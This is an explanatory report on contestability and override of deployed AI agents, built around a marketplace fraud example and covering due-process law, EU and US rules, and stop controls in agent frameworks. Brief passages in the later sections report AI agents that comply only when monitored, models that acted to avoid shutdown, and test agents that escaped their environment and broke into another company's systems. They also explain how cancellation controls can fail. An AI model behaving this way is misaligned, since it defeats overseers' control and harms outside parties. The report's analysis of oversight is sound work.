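# Measuring contestability and override capacity in deployed AI agents

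## What does it mean to contest or override an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, with limited human direction at each step. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, but an agent can edit a customer record, issue a refund, send an email or close an account itself. Some of these actions will be wrong, and people need ways to stop, undo or object to them. Researchers in human–computer interaction, computer security, law and philosophy have studied how people can do this, using overlapping terms that do not always mean the same thing.

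"Agent" has no consensus definition, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore digital regulator's guidance for organisations deploying agents. The framework instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a user's goal. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adds that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the task is running, so two runs of the same agent on the same task can take different paths. This matters for later disputes because there is no script that people can read to settle them.

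Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to stop fraud. A small seller's orders jump overnight after a popular blog recommends her product. The agent mistakes the jump for fraud, suspends her account, cancels her pending orders and emails the customers. The marketplace is the deployer, meaning the organisation that runs the agent and controls its accounts and permissions. The user, who gives the agent its task, is an employee on the marketplace's fraud team. An affected party is anyone whose interests the action materially changes, which here includes the seller and her customers. The customers may never learn that an agent was involved.

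### How an agent's action comes about

A language model on its own only produces output. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists four components that turn output into action: the model, a harness of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines what files and systems the agent can reach. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines "harness" more broadly, as all the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps state and produces effects outside itself. The broader definition is more useful for questions about stopping or appealing an agent's actions because it also includes approval steps and logs.

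In the seller's case, the harness gives the model her order history, the fraud policy and a list of available tools. The model outputs a structured request to suspend her account. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions and against any rule that a person must approve suspensions. If the request passes, the marketplace's account system changes her status and the result goes back to the model. The model then outputs a request to cancel the orders, followed by one to send the emails.

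Most of the points where somebody could have changed this outcome lie outside the model. If the marketplace had let the agent flag accounts but not suspend them, the same model output would have added an entry to an employee's queue. IMDA uses the term "action-space" for the range of actions open to an agent, and says it depends on the agent's tools and permissions. It treats autonomy separately, as depending on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved.

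### Override, rollback, contestation and recourse

Override capacity is the practical ability of an authorised person or mechanism to block, stop or replace an agent's action early enough to affect the outcome. A fraud-team employee who refuses the suspension at the harness's approval prompt has overridden it. So has one who halts the agent after the suspension but before the emails go out, though this prevents less harm.

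Rollback restores the state that existed before an action. The marketplace can probably reactivate the account, and perhaps recreate the orders if the customers still want the goods, but it cannot unsend the emails. Compensation is a later action, such as an apology or a voucher, that offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state. Rollback does not require anyone to decide who was right. An engineer could reactivate every account that the agent suspended overnight without reviewing the cases.

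To contest the suspension, the seller has to claim that it was wrong and get someone to review the claim. Recourse can also end with her account open, but in machine-learning research it means that a person takes the decision as correct and changes her own situation to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative. They describe contestation as backward-looking and adversarial, because it aims to change a past decision and the institution may prefer that nobody finds the error.

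Recourse and contestation also call for different information. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that screens job applicants. "With one more internship you would have got an interview" helps with recourse, because the applicant can get an internship. "If you had been white you would have got an interview" is useless as advice but is very strong grounds for a challenge. For recourse, the seller might be told to keep daily orders under some limit. She could do that and recover her business, and the marketplace would never find out that it had made a mistake.

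The terminology is still inconsistent. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) points out that lawyers use "recourse" to mean righting a wrong, for example through compensation. That is nearly the opposite of what the word means in machine learning.

### Who holds which ability

Usually, the deployer or user overrides an AI agent's action, and the affected party contests it. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) make roughly this distinction in *Contestable AI by Design* when they map features of AI systems to the people who use them. Human controllers correct or override a system's decisions, while the people subject to those decisions contest them through explanations, requests for human intervention and tools for scrutiny. Designers can sometimes give decision subjects direct controls as well.

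*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes parking enforcement in Amsterdam, an ordinary public service that shows the split. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks each plate against a national parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for a misread plate or an excuse such as unloading and, if unsure, sends a colleague by scooter. The inspector can stop a fine before the city issues it, while the car's owner can only appeal afterwards, within six weeks, on a website that shows the photographs.

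Most controls in current agent products are for overriding actions rather than contesting them. According to Anthropic, users of its Claude apps can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so Claude can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. These settings protect the calendar's owner but not the person who receives the invitation.

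A deployment can therefore have either ability without the other. One marketplace might require approval for every suspension and keep a working stop button, yet never tell sellers why it suspended them or where to write. Another might let its agent suspend accounts with nobody watching, then send each seller the reason, a case number and access to an independent reviewer. Technically, a stop needs a control that takes effect at the moment of a tool call, while a later challenge needs a record of what happened and on whose authority. The deployment checklist in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of access control for agents, has separate items on whether revoking a task halts calls already in flight and whether the audit record would let someone adjudicate a challenge to a completed action.

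Published work on agents covers what they can do in much more detail than either kind of control. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly showed how tools mediate an agent's actions and 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 6 were clear about where checkpoints were placed, 2 about recovery and 1 about contestability. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail rather than a representative sample, and a company may well have an appeals desk that its engineering notes never mention. The counts are evidence of what developers and researchers write about, but only weak evidence of what deployers have built.

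### Broad and narrow definitions of contestability

Alfrink and colleagues give the best-known broad account, based on a systematic review of earlier work. They define contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, from design to operation, with a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers. A system with a human in the loop meets this definition only if decision subjects can exchange arguments with that human. On this account, people can contest a system before it makes any decisions. Sellers could contest the fraud agent before its launch, for example, by disputing what should count as a sign of fraud. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) documents similarly broad challenges, including some that reject a use of AI as inappropriate no matter how well the system performs.

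Lyons and colleagues studied what people take contestability to mean by analysing 65 submissions to a 2019 Australian government consultation on a draft AI ethics framework, which listed contestability as a principle. Some submitters saw it as an end in itself, others as a means to accountability or fairness. They broadly agreed that it protects individuals against more powerful decision makers, and most expected it to work through the processes people already use against human decisions, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts. Many insisted on redress in the form of a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the effects. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, so the study provides little evidence of what people affected by the decisions want. The draft framework gave a right of challenge to the person affected by an algorithm. The later text, which Lyons,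 Miller and Velloso (2020) reproduce in *Fair and Responsible AI*, extends that right to an affected "person, community, group or environment".

The narrow accounts date from 2026. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable when the person it concerns receives information that gives her grounds to demand its revocation. They use "revocation" broadly, to include review, correction or a rerun. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision.

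Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) formalize a similar idea in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. In the seller's case, let *y* be 1 if she is committing fraud and 0 if she is not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of fraud given her features *x*, and let τ be the threshold above which the marketplace has chosen to suspend sellers. In practice, the marketplace relies on a model's estimate of *p*(*x*), computed from whatever data it holds. The decision is *normatively* contestable if it differs from *y*, which here means that the marketplace suspended an honest seller. It is *epistemically* contestable if it differs from the decision the marketplace would have reached by comparing the true *p*(*x*) with τ.

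Suppose τ is 0.9 and 95 per cent of sellers with exactly her pattern of orders are fraudsters. Suspending her then follows correctly from the marketplace's own rule, but it is still wrong about her. To win, she needs evidence the agent neglected, such as the blog post that explains the jump. If a faulty data feed had turned 40 orders into 400, she could instead point to an incorrect feature value. Freiesleben and colleagues also recognise a third kind of evidence, which is disagreement among equally supported models, some of which would have cleared her.

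The choice of definition affects which complaints an evaluator counts. Huang and Grote prefer their narrow definition because one person disputing one decision needs different information from a public asking whether a model should be in use at all. A narrow definition also gives an evaluator something definite to count, but it leaves out complaints that many sellers would think legitimate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately exclude challenges to the decision maker's norms, so their framework doesn't cover a seller who argues that a threshold of 0.9 is too low or that suspension without warning is unfair. A focus on individual decisions can also miss patterns. If the agent suspends honest sellers mostly in one region, no single seller can see it, a point several of the Australian submissions made about discrimination.

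Broad definitions carry the opposite risk, that a deployer gets credit for openness without restoring anyone's account. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina et al., 2025) proposes, as a formal condition, that a system is contestable if every stakeholder has at least one input on which a challenge would succeed. A challenge can succeed by correcting the decision or by adapting the system, such as through a model update. Read literally, this would let the marketplace retrain its model after the seller's complaint, leave her suspended, and count the challenge as a success.

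For agents, a definition between these poles works best: contestability is the practical ability of an affected party to challenge an action, have it reviewed and obtain a remedy if it was wrong. This definition keeps the narrow focus on a particular past action, but it adds review and remedy, which Huang and Grote treat as background conditions, and it covers people other than the decision subject. The wider coverage matters because the narrow accounts model a single decision about a single person, whereas the fraud agent made one such decision and then took two further actions that affected other people. A customer whose order disappeared has a grievance even though nobody classified that customer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a similar test: whether an affected person can see how to challenge the outcome, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation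 and a remedy. Under this definition, outside audits and sellers' involvement in design make contestability more likely but are not part of it, so an evaluator can assess them separately.

### Why these are properties of a deployment, and in what sense they concern safety

Two marketplaces could run the same model and differ completely on all of this. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) gives part of the reason in its notation, where an agent's behaviour depends on both the model's parameters and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The seller also needs things outside the scaffold, including a working address to write to and a reviewer with the authority to reopen her account.

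The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AI safety is not a model property, in an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2024). A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some interventions do belong at the level of the model. The reply has a point about override. Anthropic trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations, and reports that Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. A model that stops to ask gives people a chance to override it that a fixed rule might have missed. A stop also works better on an agent that does not resist it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that research on access control assumes an agent that follows external enforcement, while safety researchers worry about agents that comply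 only when someone is monitoring them. The model contributes less to contestability, because it can write the seller an accurate notice but cannot provide her with a reviewer.

Contestability and override both improve safety in a loose sense, by limiting how long an error lasts and how far it spreads. In formal verification, a "safety property" is stricter and guarantees that a system never enters a bad state. Contestability can't guarantee this because it begins to work only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that the fraud agent wrongly suspends 20 sellers a day for 30 days each, and that ten days pass before anyone halts it. Together, those sellers lose 6,000 days of trading. Faster appeals shorten the suspension for those who object. If an upheld appeal on the second day also leads the marketplace to halt the agent, the loss falls to 1,200 days, and most of the benefit goes to sellers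 the agent never suspended. In a submission included in the study by Lyons and colleagues, a working group at Monash University valued contestability because without it, failing systems "can go undetected for long periods of time".

A mistake can also spread within a single case. If someone halts the agent after the suspension but before the emails go out, the mistake stays in the marketplace's own database, where an engineer can reverse it. A minute later, customers have the emails and some are buying from someone else. Contestation rarely happens early enough to prevent this. Moreira and colleagues list latency among its limits, because people cannot challenge a system in real time if it operates faster than they can react. Contestation also depends on people noticing the harm and having the energy to object. In another of the Australian submissions, a forum at the consultancy KPMG warned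 that "the onus of contest shouldn't rest solely with victims".

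## What do due-process standards require?

Due process requires an authority to follow a fair procedure when it takes something important away from a person. The US Constitution forbids government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and other legal systems have similar rules under names such as natural justice or procedural fairness. Courts have spent decades working out what a fair procedure must contain, so their rulings are a natural starting point for testing whether people can contest an AI agent's actions. But the courts had in mind human officials, who usually made one decision at a time and could explain it afterwards.

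### The elements of a fair procedure

*Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case, covers most of the elements of due process. New York City was cutting off welfare payments to people its caseworkers judged ineligible. Seven days before the payments stopped, a recipient got a letter giving the reasons, and she could reply in writing to a more senior official. She could speak and question witnesses only at a full hearing, which took place after the payments had stopped. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while she waited.

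Everything else depends on notice, which must reach the affected party and cover what happened, on whose authority and how to object. The Court found no fault with New York's letters, but in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950) it had ruled that a newspaper announcement was not enough for people whose addresses the sender already had. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) takes Australian administrative law as a model for challenging algorithmic decisions. Best practice there is to warn people before an adverse decision, let them respond, and explain how to seek a review once the decision is final. In the marketplace example, an email telling customers only that their orders are cancelled would not count as notice.

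A person who loses a decision needs to know the reasons for it and see the evidence, so that she can check whether the reasons are true. *Goldberg* required the decision maker to give reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, and it let welfare recipients confront the witnesses against them. An Australian "statement of reasons" should contain the findings on important facts, the material that supports them and the reasons for the decision. "Unusual order activity" may accurately describe why an agent suspended a seller, but she needs the order counts that the agent read to find any error in them.

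Many recipients could not write well enough to argue their case on paper, and a caseworker who already doubted them could not be relied on to present it for them. The Court therefore required the opportunity to be heard to be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". An appeal form that offers only a menu of standard grounds would fail this test, since the seller would have nowhere to mention the blog post.

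The decision maker must also be impartial. Under *Goldberg*, an official with some earlier involvement in a case may hear it, unless they took part in the decision under review. Lyons and colleagues warn that an algorithm reviewing an algorithm's decision might reach the same result.

It matters whether a hearing comes before or after the loss and, if after, how quick it is. The remedy depends on the forum, the person or body that decides the challenge. An Australian tribunal conducting a merits review looks again at the facts, law and policy and can substitute its own decision. A court conducting a judicial review considers only whether the process was lawful and can order the original decision maker to decide again. A seller who wins a judicial review of her suspension might therefore be suspended again through a lawful process.

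### How much procedure is enough?

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits. The government had stopped George Eldridge's payments after collecting medical reports and considering his written response, and he could have had a hearing afterwards. The Court found this sufficient, and set out three factors for deciding how much process a person is due:

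- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected recipients to cope better with a gap in payments. It also thought that decisions based on specialists' medical reports were less prone to error than welfare decisions, which often involved disputes about honesty. Recipients who later won their case would receive the missed payments, though the Court acknowledged that this could take more than a year.

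The test can be written as a formula, although the Court did not do so. An extra safeguard is justified when Δ*p* × *L* > *C*, where Δ*p* is the fall in the probability of error, *L* is the loss from an error and *C* is the cost of the safeguard per case. If a prior hearing prevents 5 wrongful cut-offs in every 100 cases, and each would cost the recipient $2,000, the hearing is worth up to $100 per case. *L* is hard to price when a person may lose her home. These quantities vary between kinds of decision, which is why US law prescribes no single procedure for all of them.

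### How automation strained these elements

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described early automated decisions in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers working on Colorado's public benefits system had mistranslated more than 900 rules into code, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Nobody had debated or published the altered rules, so claimants lost benefits under policies no lawmaker had adopted. Elsewhere, automated notices gave no useful reasons, and hearing officers tended to trust the computer.

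Citron proposed that agencies keep audit trails showing the facts and rules behind every "mini-decision" a system makes, and that hearing officers be required to explain in writing how much they relied on the system. She also objected to applying the *Mathews* test one hearing at a time. Paying an expert $20,000 to examine the code isn't worth it in a dispute over a $500 benefit, but it is if the same bug affects 10,000 people.

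The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system that estimated their effect on pupils' test results, and used the ratings to end some contracts. The company behind EVAAS kept its source code and methodology as trade secrets. Twelve teachers and their union sued. In 2017, a federal court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, even though data-entry or coding errors could have distorted them. The district had also told teachers that fixing a mistake in one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's scores.

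The court ruled that the teachers' due-process claim could go to trial, and the district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify. Lyons and colleagues describe the teachers as having won their constitutional argument, but the court had only allowed the claim to go to trial. The judge also said that the company could keep its trade secrets, and that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy of relying on them.

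### What EU law gives a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, explicitly gives people the right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or legislation authorises it. If the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Legislation that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

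Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise neither company might owe the applicant anything.

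The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), began when a mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Providing a complex formula would not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court tied this right of explanation to Article 22(3), because people need to understand a decision to contest it.

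Article 22(3) gives limited protection. The human who intervenes can be an employee of the organisation that made the decision. The organisation normally has a month to tell the person what it has done about her request, and can extend this by two months. The article does not entitle a wrongly suspended seller to compensation for lost sales, so she would need to claim that separately. The GDPR also protects only natural persons, so it may not help a seller who trades through a company.

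The original Article 22 is still the law as of December 2026, but it may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

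The EU's AI Act adds rights for people affected by "high-risk" systems, including those for uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, credit and public benefits. The main right, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies when a deployer bases a decision on such a system's output and the decision significantly affects someone. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it, so AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

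Article 26(11), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to an Annex III system. Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator responsible for enforcement. The authority must take the complaint into account, but neither Article 85 nor Article 86 entitles the person to a fresh decision.

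These provisions now start at different times. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 26 for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which have applied since 2 August 2026. For the 16 months between those dates, people can demand an explanation from deployers that have no duty under the AI Act to tell them about the system.

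Article 86 may also be weaker than its start date suggests. The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. The Act exempts operators of most high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. A deployer could argue that Article 86 does not yet cover its system, and a court would have to decide.

Even finding the right authority can be difficult. The EU's AI Office has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems integrated into very large online platforms. It oversees deployers only if they are also the provider or part of the same group, and other deployers answer to national authorities. A seller is unlikely to know which company built the model behind her suspension. The European Commission runs a complaint form for cases within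 the AI Office's remit. Complainants must identify themselves and receive a reference number, and the Office may refer a complaint elsewhere with the complainant's consent.

The Digital Services Act is more practical for the seller. It has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, with exemptions for most small ones. Article 20 gives users at least six months to challenge certain decisions, including account suspensions, through a free internal system. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. If the complaint is well founded, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Under Article 21, the user can then go to a certified outside body, which should normally decide within 90 days, although its decision does not bind the platform.

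Articles 20 and 21 cover decisions that a platform makes because a user's information is illegal or breaches its terms. A marketplace could argue that it suspended the seller for a pattern of orders, not for anything she posted. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses would help the seller in that case, because it requires platforms to give reasons for a suspension and larger platforms to have an internal complaint system. The Commission has proposed repealing that regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus.

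### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. They allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. But the organisation must give people information about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

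California's privacy regulator issued rules that took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it. The rules apply to significant decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. Businesses must notify people before using the technology, tell them how it worked in their case if they ask and, with exceptions, let them opt out. In many cases, a business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision instead of the opt-out.

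Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, before the Act took effect. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It requires notice, an individual explanation, a way to correct data and meaningful human review. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the legislature removed the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it.

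### How well do these rules fit agents?

All these rights attach to a decision, but an agent's log is a list of steps. Suppose the fraud agent takes 200 steps in the seller's case, and 197 of them only read records or draft text. One workable approach is to count a step as a decision if it changes someone's position outside the agent, and treat the rest as evidence. The SCHUFA judgment supports looking further back when an early output determines what follows. If step 40 produced a fraud score of 0.97 and every later step relied on it, the seller needs to challenge the score. An audit trail like the one Citron proposed would let her find it.

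Counting this way misses harm that accumulates in small steps. An agent that cuts a seller's visibility in search results by 1 per cent on 50 occasions removes about 40 per cent of it, since 0.99⁵⁰ is roughly 0.61, yet no single cut is likely to count as a significant effect. A tester therefore has to add up an agent's effects on each person over time as well as examining each action. Customers are also a difficult case, because cancelling an order arguably has a legal effect on the buyer, but the agent was assessing the seller, and most of these laws focus on the person a decision is about.

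Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so adding human review can have the perverse effect of removing a person's right to contest a decision. Suppose the marketplace adds an approval prompt, and an employee studies each seller's history before confirming a suspension. The marketplace has improved its override capacity, but the decision is no longer solely automated, so the seller loses her Article 22(3) right to contest it. A token approval should not have this result, because guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who approves 300 suspensions an hour has 12 seconds for each, which is unlikely to count as meaningful oversight.

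Newer laws differ on how much human involvement takes a decision outside their rules. The UK rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement". In California, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's "materially influences" test is wider than either, because it can cover a decision in which a human took a real part. It is the most protective of the three for agents that ask a human to approve their actions.

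Constitutional due process in the US binds government but not private deployers. Houston's school district, a public body, owed its teachers due process even though a private company had built the software. A private marketplace has no such duty to its sellers, however much they stand to lose. Statutes do impose some duties on private companies. US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and credit bureaus must normally investigate disputed entries within 30 days. Where no such statute applies, a seller may have little protection beyond the contract that the marketplace wrote.

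*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that large platforms exercise something close to public authority when they set and enforce rules. It also argues that court-like appeals can make that power less arbitrary but cannot justify a private company holding it. Evaluators can apply the same tests of notice, delay and remedy to any deployer without deciding whether it should hold such power, although a failure that would be unlawful at a public agency may be merely bad practice at a private company.

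### From legal elements to test questions

The table turns each element into a question a tester could answer about a deployed agent. The questions go beyond what any one statute requires.

| Legal element | Question about the agent | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Did everyone whose interests the action materially changed learn what happened, on whose authority and how to object? | Delivery records, checked against every account, order and message the agent changed |
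| Reasons | Does the explanation identify the facts and rule behind this particular action? | Explanations from test cases with different known causes |
| Access to evidence | Can the person obtain the data the agent read and the relevant steps in its log while a challenge is still possible? | A trial request, and a comparison of log retention with appeal deadlines |
| Chance to be heard | Can the person submit a fact the agent never had, and does a reviewer consider it? | A test appeal that turns on one new fact |
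| Impartial decision maker | Is the reviewer independent of the agent and of whoever approved its action? | The reviewer's role and permissions and, for an automated reviewer, any model, prompt or data it shares with the agent |
| Timely decision | Does the decision arrive before the loss becomes permanent? | Times of the action, challenge and decision, set against the date of lasting harm |
| Effective remedy | Did a successful challenge correct all the action's effects, including later actions that relied on it? | The state of the affected systems after the appeal, not just the letter announcing success |

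### Do individual rights help those who need them most?

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the fullest case for an American right to contest in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). US proposals at the time relied mainly on systemic measures, many of them applied before anyone came to harm. Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right based on the due-process tradition, which values a hearing both for catching mistakes and for treating the person with respect. An audit might find that the fraud agent is right 98 per cent of the time, but only the seller is likely to know about the blog post.

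Kaminski and Urban classify schemes for contesting decisions on two scales, from precise rules to open-ended standards and from purely procedural schemes to those that also establish substantive rights. Article 22(3) is an open-ended standard, since organisations decide most of the procedure themselves. The Digital Services Act is closer to a set of rules, with a six-month window for complaints, a ban on purely automated review and a 90-day target for outside bodies. A tester can check those numbers directly, whereas a deployer can claim to satisfy Article 22(3) while doing very little.

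A strong objection to individual rights is that they put the work on the people least able to do it. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation. Sarah Myers West found a similar problem with appeals in a survey of 519 social media users, summarised by Lyons and colleagues. 230 had appealed against the removal of their content and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no reply. Agents could make this worse by affecting many more people.

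The objection is strongest against relying on individual rights alone. If one in ten wrongly suspended sellers appeals, and every appeal succeeds, nine in ten are still suspended. Systemic checks, such as the ombudsman investigations that Lyons and colleagues describe, can reach some of the sellers who didn't appeal. A deployer could also search for and reopen similar cases each time it upholds a challenge. Because wronged people may not appeal, a tester needs to sample actions that nobody contested, and to try out the appeal process with people who have little time, poor written English or no idea that an agent was involved.

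## Who can stop a running agent, and does the stop work?

An appeal begins after an agent has acted, but a well-timed stop can prevent some of the harm. Suppose a marketplace employee notices the seller's suspension a minute after it happens and presses a stop button. By then, the agent has queued 40 order cancellations and passed the customer emails to a subagent, a second agent that handles part of the task. If the button only stops the main agent's model from producing more output, the cancellations and emails may still go out.

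*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six technical sites where someone could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. Different companies usually control these sites, and stopping one can leave the others running. Even cutting the power does not recall an email the agent has already sent, and it may corrupt the logs people need to work out what happened.

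In practice, people have five main ways to stop an agent:

| Kind of stop | Who holds the power | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The user or one of the deployer's employees | Earlier actions, and any action that needs no approval |
| Interruption during a task | The user or deployer, through the agent's software | Tool calls in progress, subagents and queued jobs |
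| Revoking credentials | The deployer, or the service that issued them | Requests the service has already accepted, and work through other accounts |
| Suspension by a provider | The model provider, cloud company or platform | The agent's program if only the model stops, or a new copy on another server |
| Order from a court or agency | A judge or official with legal power over a company | Everything, until the company carries out the order |

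### Approval and interruption

At an approval prompt, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to decide. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a deployer have a person approve, edit or reject each tool call. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe both designs in the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with a companion report on managing agents. They also report warnings from the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity about approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts start approving them without reading. IMDA's guidance limits the problem by reserving approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual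 behaviour and boundaries that the user has set.

Faults in the software can also weaken an approval step. *Airlock* (2026) compares the built-in controls of several tools for building agents. In CrewAI, a deployer can add a check before each tool call, but some errors in the check let the call go ahead. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) documents a different fault in agent frameworks. An agent that resumes after a pause can repeat an action from before the pause, so a customer might get the same refund twice.

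Interrupting an agent mid-task is harder because some of the work is already under way. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and number of steps. In A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, an operator can cancel tasks only one at a time, and according to its documentation, "success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's AutoGen, a cancellation ends some tool calls but lets others finish. In Semantic Kernel, also from Microsoft, agents that have already received a message carry on working.

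*Airlock* describes most of these stops as "cooperative", meaning that they depend on the running work to respond to a signal. Few of these controls kill the process doing the work. *Agentao* (2026) describes another system for running agents that has the same limitation, because its cancellation signal reaches only tools that support it.

An operator may see "cancelled" on the screen while the work continues. *Stop Means Stop* confirmed that, in current frameworks, a tool can take effect after the software has reported the cancellation, and an action can finish after the software has reported that it timed out. The tests did not measure how often these faults affect real deployments, where engineers may have added their own controls.

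Subagents further complicate stopping an agent. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a manager divides a job into subtasks, some of which wait for others to finish. If the manager cancels a subtask without changing the rest of the plan, the system treats that subtask as complete and starts the ones waiting for it. Suppose the fraud agent had one subtask to check whether the seller's orders were genuine and another to cancel them if they were not. Under the same rule, stopping the check could let the cancellations go ahead even though the check never finished.

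*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) defines a successful stop more strictly: after the system accepts the command, no tool starts, no new request goes to the model, all open approval requests close, and the subagents stop. The developers tested these conditions on their own harness, and one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs. They could not find the cause. They also found that killing a run at the wrong moment could leave its command running and its lock in place. A lock prevents two programs from changing the same thing at once, so a leftover lock could stop an employee from repairing the seller's record.

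### Credentials, providers and public orders

Revoking credentials works outside the model. If the marketplace disables the email account the agent uses, the emails stop regardless of what the model outputs. This matters because some models in controlled tests have acted to avoid being shut down.

Revoking a credential blocks only the actions that require it. If the agent uses one key for the account system and another for email, disabling the first doesn't stop it from sending emails. The agent's program may also retry through a different tool. And if the order system has already accepted the 40 cancellations, it may process them without checking the agent's credentials again.

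The service an agent is acting on can sometimes block it too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could do this because it controlled the systems under attack, whereas the seller doesn't control the marketplace's account system.

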